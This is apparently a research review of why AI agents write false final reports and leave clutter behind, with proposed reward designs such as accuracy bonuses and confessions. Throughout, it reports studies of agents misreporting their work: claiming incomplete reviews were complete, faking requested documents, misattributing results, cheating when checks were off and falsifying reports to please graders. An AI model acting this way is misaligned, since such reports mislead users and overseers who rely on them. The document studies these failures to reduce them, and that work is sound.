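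The laboratory figures are higher mainly because their denominators include only cases where something went wrong. In OverclaimBench, 80.4% of reviews in those cases were misleading, compared with 54.6% of all reviews. Guo and colleagues' tasks were designed to fail, whereas SWE-chat includes many jobs that the agent finished and could easily describe correctly. OverclaimBench also counts failing to mention a gap as misleading, while Yang and colleagues looked for unfaithful claims. Task length probably matters too, since an agent reading hundreds of files has more opportunities to stop early than one making a small edit.

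SWE-chat is biased toward early adopters working on public code. It may also underrepresent failed work, because sessions whose results developers abandoned may never have reached the logs. Yang and colleagues present the 37.24% as a description of their sample rather than an estimate for the whole collection.

### Numbers in papers by research agents

A research paper is an especially demanding final report. In the benchmark *Into the Unknown*, nine agents each attempted 15 open research problems, running experiments and writing up the results. Only 21 of the 135 papers passed an integrity check by a language model. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examines what went wrong in the others.

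The pass rate is low partly because a paper had to meet all of its integrity criteria, which numbered about 18. The papers failed 20% of the individual checks. They failed 52% of the checks on whether the text matched the code and 38% of those on whether numbers could be traced to recorded results, but only 1% of those for hard-coded values. One paper claimed 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320.

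Alfaqeeh and colleagues then checked 211 reported results from 18 papers by hand and found that 53 lacked proper support. Of these, 47 appeared in the agent's files but belonged to something else, such as a different experiment or the baseline method, and the other six had no source in the files. After correcting for how they sampled the results, they estimated that 81% of the unsupported results were misattributed. Some papers reported a standard deviation as a mean, or the result of one run as the average of several.

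As in the coding sessions, most errors came from the agent inaccurately describing work it had really done. The exact pass rate is less certain. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a second model judge 30 of the papers, it passed 12, while the original judge passed 6.

### From one model generation to the next

Developers' own tests suggest that some kinds of false report are becoming rarer. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model summarises a ready-made transcript of a coding task that contains failures a user would probably miss. Fable 5 wrote a dishonest summary in 4.6% of cases, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Sonnet 4.6. These figures come from Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), an account of Anthropic's June 2026 system card (a developer's report on its tests of a new model).

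In OverclaimBench, however, the same Fable 5 misled in 75.5% of its incomplete reviews. One likely reason is that a failed test leaves an error message in the transcript, but an unopened file leaves no trace, so the agent has to compare what it read with everything in the directory to report what it missed. Recent models may have become good at reporting failures they can see but still not check for work they never did. Another difference between the tests is that in OverclaimBench the model reports on its own work.

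Internal use also gives a less favourable picture than the summary test. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), another account of the June card, describes recurring failures that Anthropic documented from 886 sessions with Mythos 5, the restricted-access version of the model. They include skipping checks that would have taken almost no effort and presenting guesses as facts. Anthropic also found a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

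The next version, Mythos 5.1, is less likely than previous models to claim falsely that it has completed a task, according to the summary of Anthropic's *System Card* for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026). But the summary also describes it as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, because it more often follows instructions to assert something it knows to be false. We therefore can't treat honesty as a single quality that rises or falls with each release.

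In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The flags cover all kinds of misaligned behaviour, so false claims of success may have fallen by more or less than half.

The newest models also did better in the research papers' comparison, which was made outside the companies. GPT-5.6 Sol passed the integrity check on 6 of 15 problems and GPT-6 Astra on 11. Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 passed on none, and Opus 5.5 passed on 4. The improvement wasn't steady, though, since Opus 4.8 met 65.3% of the criteria and Opus 5 met 59.5%.

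Opus 5.5 also did much worse on a stricter test. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that certifies a number only if it can match the number to the right result in the agent's files. It certified 76% of GPT-6 Astra's numbers but only 14% of Opus 5.5's. The program misses many numbers that have a proper source, so the other 86% aren't necessarily wrong. But the judge checked only a few headline figures per paper, and Opus 5.5 may have been more careful with those than with the rest.

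### Whether reports get worse towards the end

If training neglected the end of the episode in particular, we might expect final reports to be less accurate than the updates an agent gives along the way. None of these studies makes that comparison. OverclaimBench scores only the final message and the brief, and Yang and colleagues took one report per session and did not compare early reports with late ones.

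A fair comparison would need to count errors per claim. Suppose each claim has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, whether it appears in a brief update or a final report. An update with one claim would contain an error 10% of the time, while a final report with six claims would contain at least one error 47% of the time. Counting messages with any error would therefore make the final report look far less reliable, even though the agent was equally accurate in both.

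The closest evidence comes from Guo and colleagues, who varied whether the agent had a second task after a failed download. With a second task, three models left the failure out of their answers in 80.8% of cases on average, compared with 68.8% without one. The second task didn't make the agents fake the document more often, so its main effect seems to have been on what they reported. Agents may therefore be more likely to leave a failure out of the report if other work comes after it. But the effect was small for one of the three models, and a request with two parts may also encourage an agent to report on the part it could do.

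Context length is not a simple explanation. Smyth and colleagues checked that each scenario's files all fit in the context window of each of the eight proprietary models. The files fill at most 27% of the smallest window in four of the five scenarios, and 76% in the proof scenario. But the agent's own reasoning and repeated reading also take up space, and a model may use a long context poorly even when everything fits.

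Models can also make false claims about checking when the context is very short. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model just one faulty proof to approve, in some runs it approved the proof and claimed to have checked it line by line. In describing the proof, the model replaced the faulty step with the correct version, which suggests that it recognised a familiar argument instead of checking the one it was given.

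Run length doesn't seem to explain the errors in research papers either. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found no clear relationship between run length and integrity after accounting for the agent and the problem (p = 0.59), though with only 15 papers per agent, they could have missed a modest effect. Papers that failed the integrity check did come from longer runs, with a median of 9.2 hours compared with 2.3 hours for papers that passed, but some agents are both slower and less reliable than others.

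Skipped work explains more. An agent that opens every file can truthfully say it did. Smyth and colleagues tested this with six models by either forbidding subagents or requiring the agent to use them. Requiring subagents increases how much gets read.

| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading share of incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |
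| Misleading share of all reviews | 46.0% | 30.5% |

Reading more files cut the number of misleading reviews by about a third, but a larger share of the reviews that were still incomplete was misleading. This doesn't necessarily mean subagents make a model less honest, since the remaining gaps may have been smaller and easier to overlook, and the main agent may not have known what its subagents had skipped. Anthropic has acknowledged that Opus 5 can pass on claims from subagents without verifying them.

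Skipped work thus determines how often an agent has a gap to report, but not whether it reports the gap. In the main experiment, agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. If false claims mostly came from overlooking a file or two, we would expect them to be much rarer among the agents that had read so little.

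### What agents leave behind

We have much less evidence on cleanup than on reports. None of the studies above counts what an agent leaves behind, so they don't show how often agents fail to clean up or whether newer models clean up better.

The fake documents that Guo and colleagues found are the closest thing to a measurement of whether agents clean up. Agents left a fake in 45.0% of the tasks where the requested document didn't exist and in 22.3% of those where the download tool was missing. The user hadn't asked for these files, and they were saved under the names of real or plausible documents, so another person or agent could later mistake them for the originals. But the agent created each fake to stand in for the requested file, which makes it a false report in the form of a file rather than a failure to clean up.

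Yang and colleagues' cases happen to include a few leftovers. One agent reported adding a tooltip in seven places, but in one of them it had added little more than an import, the line that makes the tooltip available, and never used it. The agent that pushed to the wrong repository created an extra branch there. It later put the changes in the right place, but the published description of that repair doesn't mention anyone deleting the branch. These examples show that leftovers occur, but there are too few to estimate how often.

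Session logs are a poor way to check whether an agent cleaned up. They show the commands it ran, but a script can create files or start processes without printing anything about them. Yang and colleagues couldn't restore the original working environments from the transcripts, so they couldn't have listed what remained at the end. OverclaimBench runs each agent in a sealed container, which researchers could inspect afterwards, but its agents review files, which creates little to clean up. Repairing software in such a container would be a better test, since the agent would have reasons to write scripts, start servers and add debugging code.

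*Into the Unknown* comes closer to providing the data for a study of cleanup, because the benchmark's release includes each agent's complete working directory. It also shows why counting extra files would be misleading. Alfaqeeh and colleagues could trace numbers to their sources only because the agents had kept their intermediate results. An agent that deleted everything except its paper would have had no extra files, but nobody could have checked the paper.

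A cleanup test needs to list what the agent should keep as well as what it should delete. In the 40-turn repair, the agent should keep the fix and delete the debugging script. The log of a failed test is harder to classify, because it may look like clutter but be the only evidence that the final report is false.

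## Telling a missing reward from a misdirected one

Agents often write false final reports, but the error rates don't explain why. At least four explanations fit them, and more than one may be true of the same agent:

- Missing reward: the reward doesn't depend on the report, so the agent keeps the reporting habits it had before reinforcement learning.
- Misdirected reward: a person or a model reads the report and gives credit for confident claims, so training shapes the last turn efficiently but in the wrong direction.
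- Spillover: the agent learns to claim success on other tasks, and the habit spreads to its reports because all its behaviour depends on the same weights.
- Inability: the agent can't tell that its work has failed, or no longer has the evidence in its context.

### A judge that sometimes believes false claims

In the 40-turn repair, the agent claims success after 60% of its failures. If hidden tests alone determine the reward, the agent earns 0 after a failure whether it claims success or reports the failure, so the expected update to the log-odds of claiming success is zero.

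Now add a judge that reads the report but not the record. After a failed repair, it rewards a false claim 30% of the time and never rewards an admission. The average reward after a failure is $0.6 \times 0.3 = 0.18$, so a false claim has an advantage of $0.3 - 0.18 = +0.12$ and an admission has an advantage of $0 - 0.18 = -0.18$. The expected push towards claiming success is

$$0.6 \times 0.4 \times 0.12 \;+\; 0.4 \times (-0.6) \times (-0.18) = 0.072 .$$

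This judge rejects 70% of false claims but still trains the agent to make them, because admitting failure never earns any reward. The push towards false claims depends only on the difference between the rewards for the two reports. It is 0.072 here, 1.5 times the push towards honesty when admitting failure earned 0.2.

With a step size of 0.01 and GRPO's division by the standard deviation, 10,000 failures would raise the rate of false claims from 60% to about 98%. We would expect random drift alone to leave the rate between 48% and 71%.

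The judge also weakens training on the repair itself. Once the agent always claims success, a failed repair earns 0.3 on average, so a successful repair earns only 0.7 more than a failed one, down from 1.

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) tested this kind of incentive by training small models with GRPO. In one task, the model labels a Python function "correct" or "buggy". The label "correct" earns a fixed reward $b$ even when it's false, because tests can't confirm that a function is correct. The label "buggy" earns $r$ only if the model also supplies an input on which the function fails. Most of the runs used logic puzzles with the same reward structure. If the model's supporting evidence is valid with probability $p$, an honest answer earns $pr$ on average and a bluff earns $b$.

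No run with $pr$ above $b$ ended in collapse, defined as 20% honest answers or fewer. Nine matched pairs of runs with $pr$ below $b$ compared two rewards that had the same average at the start. One rewarded honest answers only when the evidence was valid, and the other rewarded them at random. All nine runs with the random reward collapsed. Five of the nine runs that checked the evidence ended with at least 60% honest answers, because the models got better at producing valid evidence, which raised $p$.

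An agent reporting a failed repair has no such way back. Admitting failure earns nothing, however well the agent does it.

### Predictions

The explanations differ in what should happen to the rate of false claims after failures.

| Explanation | Longer training | A different grader for the report | Report hidden from the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing reward | Drifts in different directions in different runs | Changes only if the new grader uses the report | No change |
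| Misdirected reward | Rises towards 100% | Moves towards whichever report earns more | Stops rising, but doesn't fall back |
| Spillover | Follows what other tasks reward | Spillover continues alongside any new push | Spillover continues |
| Inability | Falls if the agent gets better at checking its work | No direct change | No change |

These predictions are easiest to test on an agent that claims success after only some of its failures. If it makes false claims after 99% of them, the push from the judge is only about 0.003, so the rate of false claims would barely change whether the reward was missing or misdirected.

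Hiding the report during training changes what the agent learns next, while telling a trained agent that nobody will read the report tests whether it has already learned to behave differently when it expects a grader.

To tell whether inability explains an agent's false claims, we need to know how often an honest agent would be wrong. Suppose half of all fixes fail, and the agent's own tests catch 60% of the failures without ever rejecting a working fix. An agent that reports "fixed" whenever its tests pass would report 40% of its failed fixes as successes, and 29% of its claims of success would be false. If 90% of its fixes worked, it would still misreport 40% of the failures, but only about 4% of its claims would be false. The share of false claims can therefore fall because the agent's fixes improved, even if its reporting did not.

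### Reports that earn nothing either way

*EnvOpt* (2026), which studies how to improve training environments for agents, contains a clear case of a missing reward. In two recorded attempts at one task, the environment rejected a delivery. One agent acknowledged the error, while the other claimed that the delivery had already happened. Both later completed an approved delivery and earned full reward, because the verifier checked the final state and not what the agents had written.

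Such a reward wouldn't teach the agent to claim success, even though successful episodes usually end with that claim, because the pushes on an ungraded report cancel after a success just as they do after a failure. A missing reward can preserve a habit of claiming success, but it can't explain why the habit would grow in run after run.

In April 2025, the research lab Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 claimed to have run code for users when it had no tool for doing so. Transluce offered an early version of the argument that outcome rewards cause false reports, suggesting that if training rewards only correct answers, the model has no incentive to admit that it can't solve a problem.

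When the final answer is graded, the reward is misdirected even without a gullible judge, because a guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 on average and "I don't know" earns 0. This gives the same push of 0.072 toward guessing. If the grader checks only the answer, the reward for accurately describing how the model reached it is missing.

Some of o3's false statements look more like habits from earlier training than attempts to please a grader. It told one user that it needed a weekend to read documents it had read in 36 seconds. Few users would want it to take longer, so it's hard to see what reward the claim could have earned. A person given the same documents might have said it truthfully, and a model trained on human writing could have learned to say it too.

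### Behaviour that depends on what the grader wants

If training on a misdirected reward has taught a model to please graders, its honesty should depend on what it believes graders reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using checkpoints from OpenAI's reinforcement learning run for o3. The run was aimed at capabilities and included no safety training.

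The researchers made two copies of each checkpoint and trained them on invented documents such as news articles and internal memos. One copy learned that the grader rewarded completing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other learned the reverse. The documents described these preferences without showing how any model behaved, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

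Both copies then faced a coding task in which a supervisor made them promise not to use a file-editing tool they needed to succeed.

| Checkpoint | Promise broken: grader wants completion | Promise broken: grader wants honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

A model that sided with leadership would have shown a negative gap. The gap also grew between the two checkpoints in a test where the model had to falsify reports to a regulator to complete the task.

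Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend in style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, the models increasingly followed the grader's supposed preference over that of users, leadership or European law. When two parties other than the grader conflicted, the models' choices changed comparatively little, so later checkpoints don't simply follow whatever the documents say about authority.

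A missing reward alone doesn't easily explain these results, since drift wouldn't tie honesty to beliefs about the grader. But they don't show that o3's graders rewarded false reports. In the promise test, dishonesty helps the agent complete the task, whereas a false report after a failed repair changes no test result. The models may have learned to please graders from tests of their code and then done the same when their honesty was tested, which would be spillover from rewards elsewhere.

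The comparison covers a single training run. Later checkpoints may have been better at absorbing or recalling the documents, but Højmark and colleagues examined these possibilities and concluded that they didn't explain the trend. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in other ways.

A further experiment linked the effect more directly to flawed rewards. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models on coding tasks in which they could earn reward by editing the tests. In one of the style tests, gpt-oss-120b's average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 percentage points before this training to 86 after it, and Kimi K2.5's rose from 2 to 15. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so a reward for one kind of cheating seems to have made the models more responsive to graders in general.

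In experiments with DeepSeek v4 Pro, false claims could depend on oversight in one case and not in another, even on the same task. The agent had to make a dashboard render in under 150 milliseconds without changing how it looked, and to mark its work as ready only if it succeeded. In one attempt, it met the time limit by changing the colours, noted in its reasoning that the automatic checks wouldn't catch this, and marked the work as ready. Researchers restarted the agent from just before that decision. Notifying it that the missing check was running again eliminated the cheating, while notifying it that the check was still off had little or no effect.

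In another attempt, the timings were noisy and the agent persuaded itself that its code would be fast enough on a quieter machine. It marked the work as ready in 73 of 96 restarts without the notice and in 55 of 57 with it. The agent had judged its own work badly and wasn't trying to avoid detection. This fits inability better, although its reasoning consistently leaned towards the conclusion that let it finish.

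These restarts test what a trained model responds to, but they don't show what its training rewarded. A model could have learned from human writing alone that people cheat less when someone is checking. Højmark and colleagues' comparison of checkpoints tells us more about training because it measures how the response changed during the run.

Halstead and Westover describe how a reward model could favour lies about work it has no access to. A user asks a model to follow a procedure in its reasoning, but the reward model receives only the output. Other things being equal, it would give the highest rating to an answer in which the model claims to have followed the procedure, whether or not it did. The lie is least likely to be caught when the skipped work would have led to the same answer.

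In one test, o3-mini had to factorise a number by a prescribed method. Adding a comment that the number was prime made the model more likely to lie about having followed the method. That fits a misdirected reward, but the comment also made the work seem pointless, so the model may have skipped it more often and had more occasions to lie. To separate these explanations, we would compare how often the model lied with and without the comment, counting only attempts that skipped the work.

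### Tasks that are hard to grade

Ryan Greenblatt makes the broadest case for a misdirected reward in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. He describes a tendency he calls "apparent-success-seeking", in which models try to look successful, sometimes at the expense of actually succeeding. His evidence is mostly his own work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and Anthropic has since released newer models.

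In one case, he asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can switch between tasks while it waits. The model wrote asynchronous versions of most functions but didn't make the program use them. The existing tests still passed because they ran the old code. The model's report described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When he asked whether it had actually converted the program, its answer was no.

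Greenblatt found such problems mostly on large or difficult tasks whose results a program can't easily check. He thinks the main cause is how developers grade these tasks during reinforcement learning. He guesses that the graders rewarded agents for skipping the parts where they might visibly fail and then not mentioning the omission. Misleading write-ups also fooled separate models he used as reviewers, sometimes even after he told them which kind of cheating to look for. If a similar model graded the work in training, those write-ups would earn reward.

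But tasks that are hard to grade are often also harder to do, so agents have more failures to hide. The agent may also struggle as much as the grader to tell whether the work succeeded. And developers may train on fewer such tasks, which leaves more of the agent's earlier habits in place. All four explanations predict more false reports on these tasks.

A fairer test would use the same task with two graders during training, one that sees only the write-up and one that also sees the record. Greenblatt had no access to the training process and says he often couldn't tell misalignment from a lack of ability. He is also unsure how much of the problem would remain if developers perfected the incentives in their current training tasks.

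Some of the behaviour he describes could arise without a judge. Opus 4.5 often stopped just before it ran out of context, which a penalty for long or truncated episodes might have taught it to do. It would then have ended with a cheerful summary out of old habit.

### How far a habit can spread

An update at one turn changes the model's behaviour at another if the gradients of the two choices point in similar directions. To first order, the change in the log-odds at the second turn equals the push at the first turn times the similarity of the two gradients.

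A weak connection can matter if there is a lot of other training. Suppose each chat task pushes the model by 0.1 towards sounding certain, and a fifth of that push, 0.02, carries over to its reports on failed repairs. With four chat tasks for every failed repair, the amount carried over is 0.08, more than the 0.072 from the gullible judge.

Bottman and Oblomkov found that in one of their puzzle models, before reinforcement learning, an update on one kind of puzzle changed the model's answers on both kinds almost equally. When they trained a coding model only on buggy programs, it learned to call programs buggy, and within 30 steps it was calling every correct program buggy too, although it had called 80% of them correct before training.

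Spillover can also make a model temporarily less honest when honesty earns more reward. In puzzle runs just above the threshold, honest answers fell from 99% to between 84% and 94%, then recovered to between 94% and 98%. The model was learning to give the opposite answer on the other puzzles, where that answer was correct, and at first it gave that answer more often on these puzzles too. Similarly, an agent whose judge correctly rewards it for reporting successful repairs might claim success more often after failed ones, until it learns to separate the two situations.

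Those puzzles were very similar to each other, and we don't know how much carries over between a chat answer and the last turn of a long repair. A comparison of 20 models is weak evidence that such habits occur together. Researchers asked each model how to use a command-line tool that doesn't exist. The models that invented instructions most often also cheated at high rates on a coding task with an impossible test. However, models from the same developer tended to have similar results, so the correlation may reflect how much each company worked on both problems. A different measure of overconfidence, whether a model mentions a test that its change broke, gave a weaker and less certain correlation.

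### Whether the agent could have told the truth

The best case for inability is a task in which the agent never sees evidence that it failed. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) tested an agent that wrote code to operate a company's business software. The agent almost always reported success, whether its solution was optimal, poor or wrong. A wrong field name produced an error message, but a poor business decision didn't. In one case the agent made up a rule that damaged LED boards had to go in the fridge, and its code ran without errors.

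An agent can't admit a failure it has no way of noticing, although it could say that it hasn't checked. The paper suggests that coding agents learn during training to treat a task as complete once the code runs. If so, both this habit carried over from coding tasks and the lack of evidence would contribute to unreported failures, and this experiment can't separate the two causes.

In other cases the model clearly had the information. Greenblatt's agent admitted that it hadn't done the conversion as soon as he asked. Researchers also asked gpt-oss-120b whether its work was complete and correct after it had taken shortcuts on a task to fix type errors. The model acknowledged a problem in its private reasoning in 92% of cases, but in its answer in only 33%.

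A model may also retain the information without writing it down. Before reinforcement learning, Bottman and Oblomkov trained a simple classifier to read the right answer to each puzzle from a model's internal activations. They then applied the same classifier to ten models that had collapsed into bluffing. Although these models gave the same answer to nearly every puzzle, the classifier still scored a random puzzle of one kind higher than a random puzzle of the other kind 92–99% of the time.

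A different reward can bring some of this information out. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes a model that makes a separate statement about whether it followed its instructions. In tests designed to induce misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions without confessing in an average of 4.4% of cases. The share of violations it didn't confess must be higher, because the 4.4% is out of all cases, including those where the model behaved well.

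Greater ability doesn't necessarily prevent shortcuts either. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing the Public Score*, repeatedly asked 13 coding agents to improve a score on data whose answers were in the workspace. After five rounds, the agents with better results on hidden data were also more likely to have exploited the visible answers (rank correlation 0.77). In a separate test, explicitly forbidding this cut the share of exploitative runs from 100% to 8.3%, so the agents could usually avoid it. The study didn't examine final reports, but its results are a reason to doubt that misleading behaviour will disappear as agents improve.

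### An experiment to separate them

Comparing released models can't show whether a reward was missing or misdirected, because developers change the data, the graders and the model's abilities at the same time. A cleaner experiment would start several training runs from one checkpoint and change only the reward or the mix of tasks. Here, the agent at the starting checkpoint makes false claims after 60% of its failed repairs.

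| Training run | Reward after a failed repair | Expected push towards claiming success |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests, repairs only | 0 | 0, plus spillover from earlier turns |
| Hidden tests, with chat tasks added | 0 | The same, plus spillover from chat |
| Judge reads the report, with chat tasks | 0.3 on average for a claim, 0 for an admission | 0.072, plus the same spillover |
| Sham judge, with chat tasks | 0.18 on average, whatever the report says | Spillover only |

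The sham judge rewards failed repairs at random, giving out as much reward for them as the real judge does at the start. This controls for the effects of noisier rewards and of rewarding bad work. Comparing the two judges isolates the effect of the judge reading the report, and comparing the first two runs isolates the effect of the chat tasks.

All versions of the agent should then write reports from the same saved end states, as in the protocol for measuring late turns. To test for inability, researchers can add the output of the failed hidden tests to half of these states. An agent that still claims success with that output in its context had the evidence it needed to report the failure. Researchers can also ask the agent directly whether the tests passed, to check whether it can read the output correctly.

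Three or four runs per condition should be enough to clearly detect a judge like the one in our example. In the simple model, 10,000 failures move the log-odds of a false claim by about 3.6 with the judge, compared with a typical drift of 0.5. Spillover could be much smaller and take more runs to detect.

A developer who already uses a judge could run a smaller experiment. They would copy a checkpoint halfway through training and continue training both copies, hiding the report from the judge in one. If false claims rise only in the copy whose report the judge sees, the judge is causing the increase. If they rise equally in both, the cause is elsewhere in training.

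## Rewarding the final report and the cleanup directly

If the reward doesn't depend on the final report or the cleanup, a better estimator or loss can't make the report more honest or improve the cleanup. A developer who wants to improve either one has to grade it, and then decide which tokens the grade should affect.

### An accuracy bonus in the episode reward

The simplest method adds a bonus to the test result. Suppose in the 40-turn repair, passing the hidden tests still earns 1 and an accurate report earns another 0.5. We assume reports after a success are always accurate. After a failure, the agent claims success 60% of the time, as before.

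| Outcome | Share of episodes | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fix works, accurate report | 50% | 1.5 |
| Fix fails, agent admits it | 20% | 0.5 |
| Fix fails, agent claims success | 30% | 0 |

The average reward is 0.85, and its variance is

$$0.5 \times 1.5^2 + 0.2 \times 0.5^2 - 0.85^2 = 0.4525 .$$

After a success, the report adds no variance. After a failure, the agent earns 0.5 with probability 0.4, so the reward for the report has a variance of $0.5^2 \times 0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.06$. Half of the repairs fail, so the report turn contributes 0.03 on average, or about 7% of the total variance.

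The other 93% is already determined when the agent starts writing. At that point the expected reward is 1.5 if the fix works and $0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.2$ if it doesn't. These two values are equally likely and 1.3 apart, so their variance is $0.65^2 = 0.4225$, of which the diagnosis accounts for 0.152 and the fix for 0.270. With episode-level credit, all of this variance enters the multiplier on the report's tokens as noise.

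Raising the bonus increases the report's share of the variance, from 16% with a bonus of 1 to 28% with a bonus of 2. But the share would be only 57% even if the bonus were the entire reward, because a working fix guarantees an accurate report.

The signal is still usable. After a failed attempt, GRPO gives a report that admits the failure a multiplier of $-0.52$ and one that falsely claims success a multiplier of $-1.26$. Before the division by the standard deviation, the expected push on the log-odds of claiming success is $-0.6 \times 0.4 \times 0.5 = -0.12$. The average push reaches twice its standard error after about 20 failed attempts, or about 40 attempts in total. Liufu and colleagues' trainer uses 128 attempts per update, so an accuracy bonus could work at that scale even with episode-level credit.

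When every attempt in a group fails, only the reports make the rewards differ, and dividing by the standard deviation gives a bonus of 0.01 the same effect as a bonus of 0.5. If three of eight agents admit failure, every token in those three episodes gets an advantage of $+1.29$, including the tokens of the wrong diagnosis. Over many episodes this averages out for turns that don't affect the report, but it adds noise to the training of the repair.

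### Several reports on the same finished repair

A developer can avoid most of this noise by comparing reports on the same piece of work. This is the first step of RTPO, which starts with the last turn, except that the reward here is the report's grade:

1. Run an ordinary episode up to the final report. Save the context that the agent sees, along with the commands, outputs and file changes that the grader will need.
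2. Have the current model write eight reports from that context. A report makes no tool calls, so the trainer doesn't need to restore the environment.
3. Grade each report against the same record, giving 0.5 for an accurate report and 0 for a false one.
4. Subtract the average grade of the eight reports from each grade.
5. Apply the result only to that report's tokens. Li and colleagues divide each new attempt's loss by its length, but a constant divisor avoids giving the tokens of short reports extra weight.
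6. Train the earlier turns on the test result as usual.

Let $\bar{c}$ be the share of the eight reports that falsely claim success. A false claim has a score of $0.4$ and an advantage of $-0.5(1-\bar{c})$, while an admission has a score of $-0.6$ and an advantage of $+0.5\bar{c}$. The average push on the log-odds of claiming success is therefore

$$-0.5\,\bar{c}(1-\bar{c})(0.4 + 0.6) = -0.5\,\bar{c}(1-\bar{c}) .$$

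This is never positive, so if the grader is right, no group of eight can push the agent towards false claims. With episode-level credit, every admission after a failure pushes the agent towards them, and the update is correct only on average.

| | Whole episodes | Eight reports on one failed repair |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the average push, relative to its random variation | 0.45 per failed attempt | 4.2 per group |
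| Text to generate for a ratio of 4.2 | About 180 attempts, or 3.2 million tokens | 2,400 tokens, plus the repair itself |

The repair takes no extra compute, since the trainer needs it for the test reward anyway. Grading may take more compute than writing, because the grader has to check each of the eight reports against a much longer record. The comparison also somewhat overstates the savings, because eight reports on one repair show the agent how to report that one failure, and a training run still needs many different failures.

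The method also needs some honest reports to start with. If the agent claims success 99% of the time, all eight reports will be the same in 92% of groups, and those groups provide no gradient.

Restricting the grade to the report's tokens also removes an incentive for earlier work that would make the report more accurate. Suppose that running the full test suite before reporting raises the chance of an accurate report from 70% to 90%. Under the episode-level bonus, running the tests raises the expected reward by $0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.10$, so the agent learns to do it. If the grade affects only the report, the turns that ran the tests get no credit for making it more accurate. One solution would be to add the average grade of the eight reports to the reward for the earlier turns. This average measures how well the agent's work prepared it to report accurately, with less noise than a single grade.

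### Whether a mask keeps the two rewards apart

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tests separate rewards on a much simpler kind of report, a single number. Qwen3-8B was trained to solve mathematics problems and then state how confident it was. The reasoning and answer get an advantage based on correctness, while the confidence tokens get one based on how close the number is to a target. That target mixes the result of the attempt with the success rate of its group.

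They compared their method, DCPO, with RLCR, which combines correctness and calibration in one reward. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy.

| Training | Average accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, confidence not graded | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR, one combined reward | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO, separate advantages | 60.8% | 0.128 |
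| DCPO without the separation | 57.3% | 0.258 |

Ma and colleagues argue that a combined reward sacrifices accuracy for calibration. They reason that an overconfident model has to become less confident, and if its more confident answers are also more often right, moving away from them lowers accuracy. On the AIME 2024 competition, RLCR scored 32.8%, compared with 40.0% for GRPO. But RLCR scored higher than GRPO on three of the five benchmarks, and the losses came from two competitions with only 30 problems each. The last row of the table is better evidence for separation, because it shows the results when only separation is removed from the method.

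A mask selects which tokens a reward applies to, but the same weights produce all the tokens, so training the confidence tokens can also change the answers. One of the paper's tests suggests this happened. When Ma and colleagues removed the group's success rate from the confidence target, they changed only the reward for the confidence tokens, yet accuracy fell from 60.8% to 58.7%. A drop this small may be variation between training runs.

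The group's success rate would be a poor target for a final report, because it would reward an agent for saying how often agents fix this kind of bug, when the user wants to know whether this fix worked. Even for the confidence numbers, using only the group's rate raised the calibration error from 0.128 to 0.209.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) rules out spillover by putting the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of additional weights that is switched off while the main model works. Training the adapter therefore can't change how the model does its work. It also can't make the model's ordinary reports more honest, so someone has to request a separate report with the adapter switched on.

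### Confessions

In December 2025, OpenAI introduced a method that adds a second statement after the model's answer, called a confession, without changing the answer or its reward. A system message prompts the model to report on its own compliance. The model lists the objectives that a good answer should have met, reports whether it met each one and why, and lists uncertainties and judgement calls. A judge rewards the confession only for honesty.

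A model that confesses to cheating keeps the reward it got by cheating. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a tip line where people can report themselves and keep what they took. The incentive to confess depends on the model keeping that reward. Suppose that a false claim in the repair report has earned 0.3, that a truthful confession earns 0.5, and that the judge accepts half of all false confessions. Telling the truth then earns $0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8$, and lying again earns $0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55$ on average. If the developer took back the 0.3 whenever the model confessed, telling the truth would earn only 0.5, less than the 0.55 from lying.

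The judge doesn't have to be very accurate. Barak and colleagues argue that honest confessions earn more reward than false ones as long as the judge confirms a truthful confession more often than it believes a false one. They expect judges to meet this condition because a model that cheated can show how it did so, and checking one specific admission is easier than searching an answer for everything that might be wrong with it.

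One of their experiments supports the argument. The model had to write texts whose sentences had prescribed word counts, and the same weak judge graded both the texts and the confessions. The judge couldn't count well, and the model learned to put "(12)" after sentences that didn't have 12 words. During training, the judge got worse at spotting violations in the texts, while the accuracy of the confessions rose toward 100%. In one confession, the model reported that it had labelled the sentences but missed the counts.

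The experiment also shows that rewards can train two segments in opposite directions, since the model became more honest in its confessions while it was learning to deceive the judge in its answers. An agent's final report is part of its answer, so the agent could claim success there, get rewarded by a judge that missed the false claim, and then truthfully confess that the repair had failed. The confession would help the user only if a person or program read it and corrected the report.

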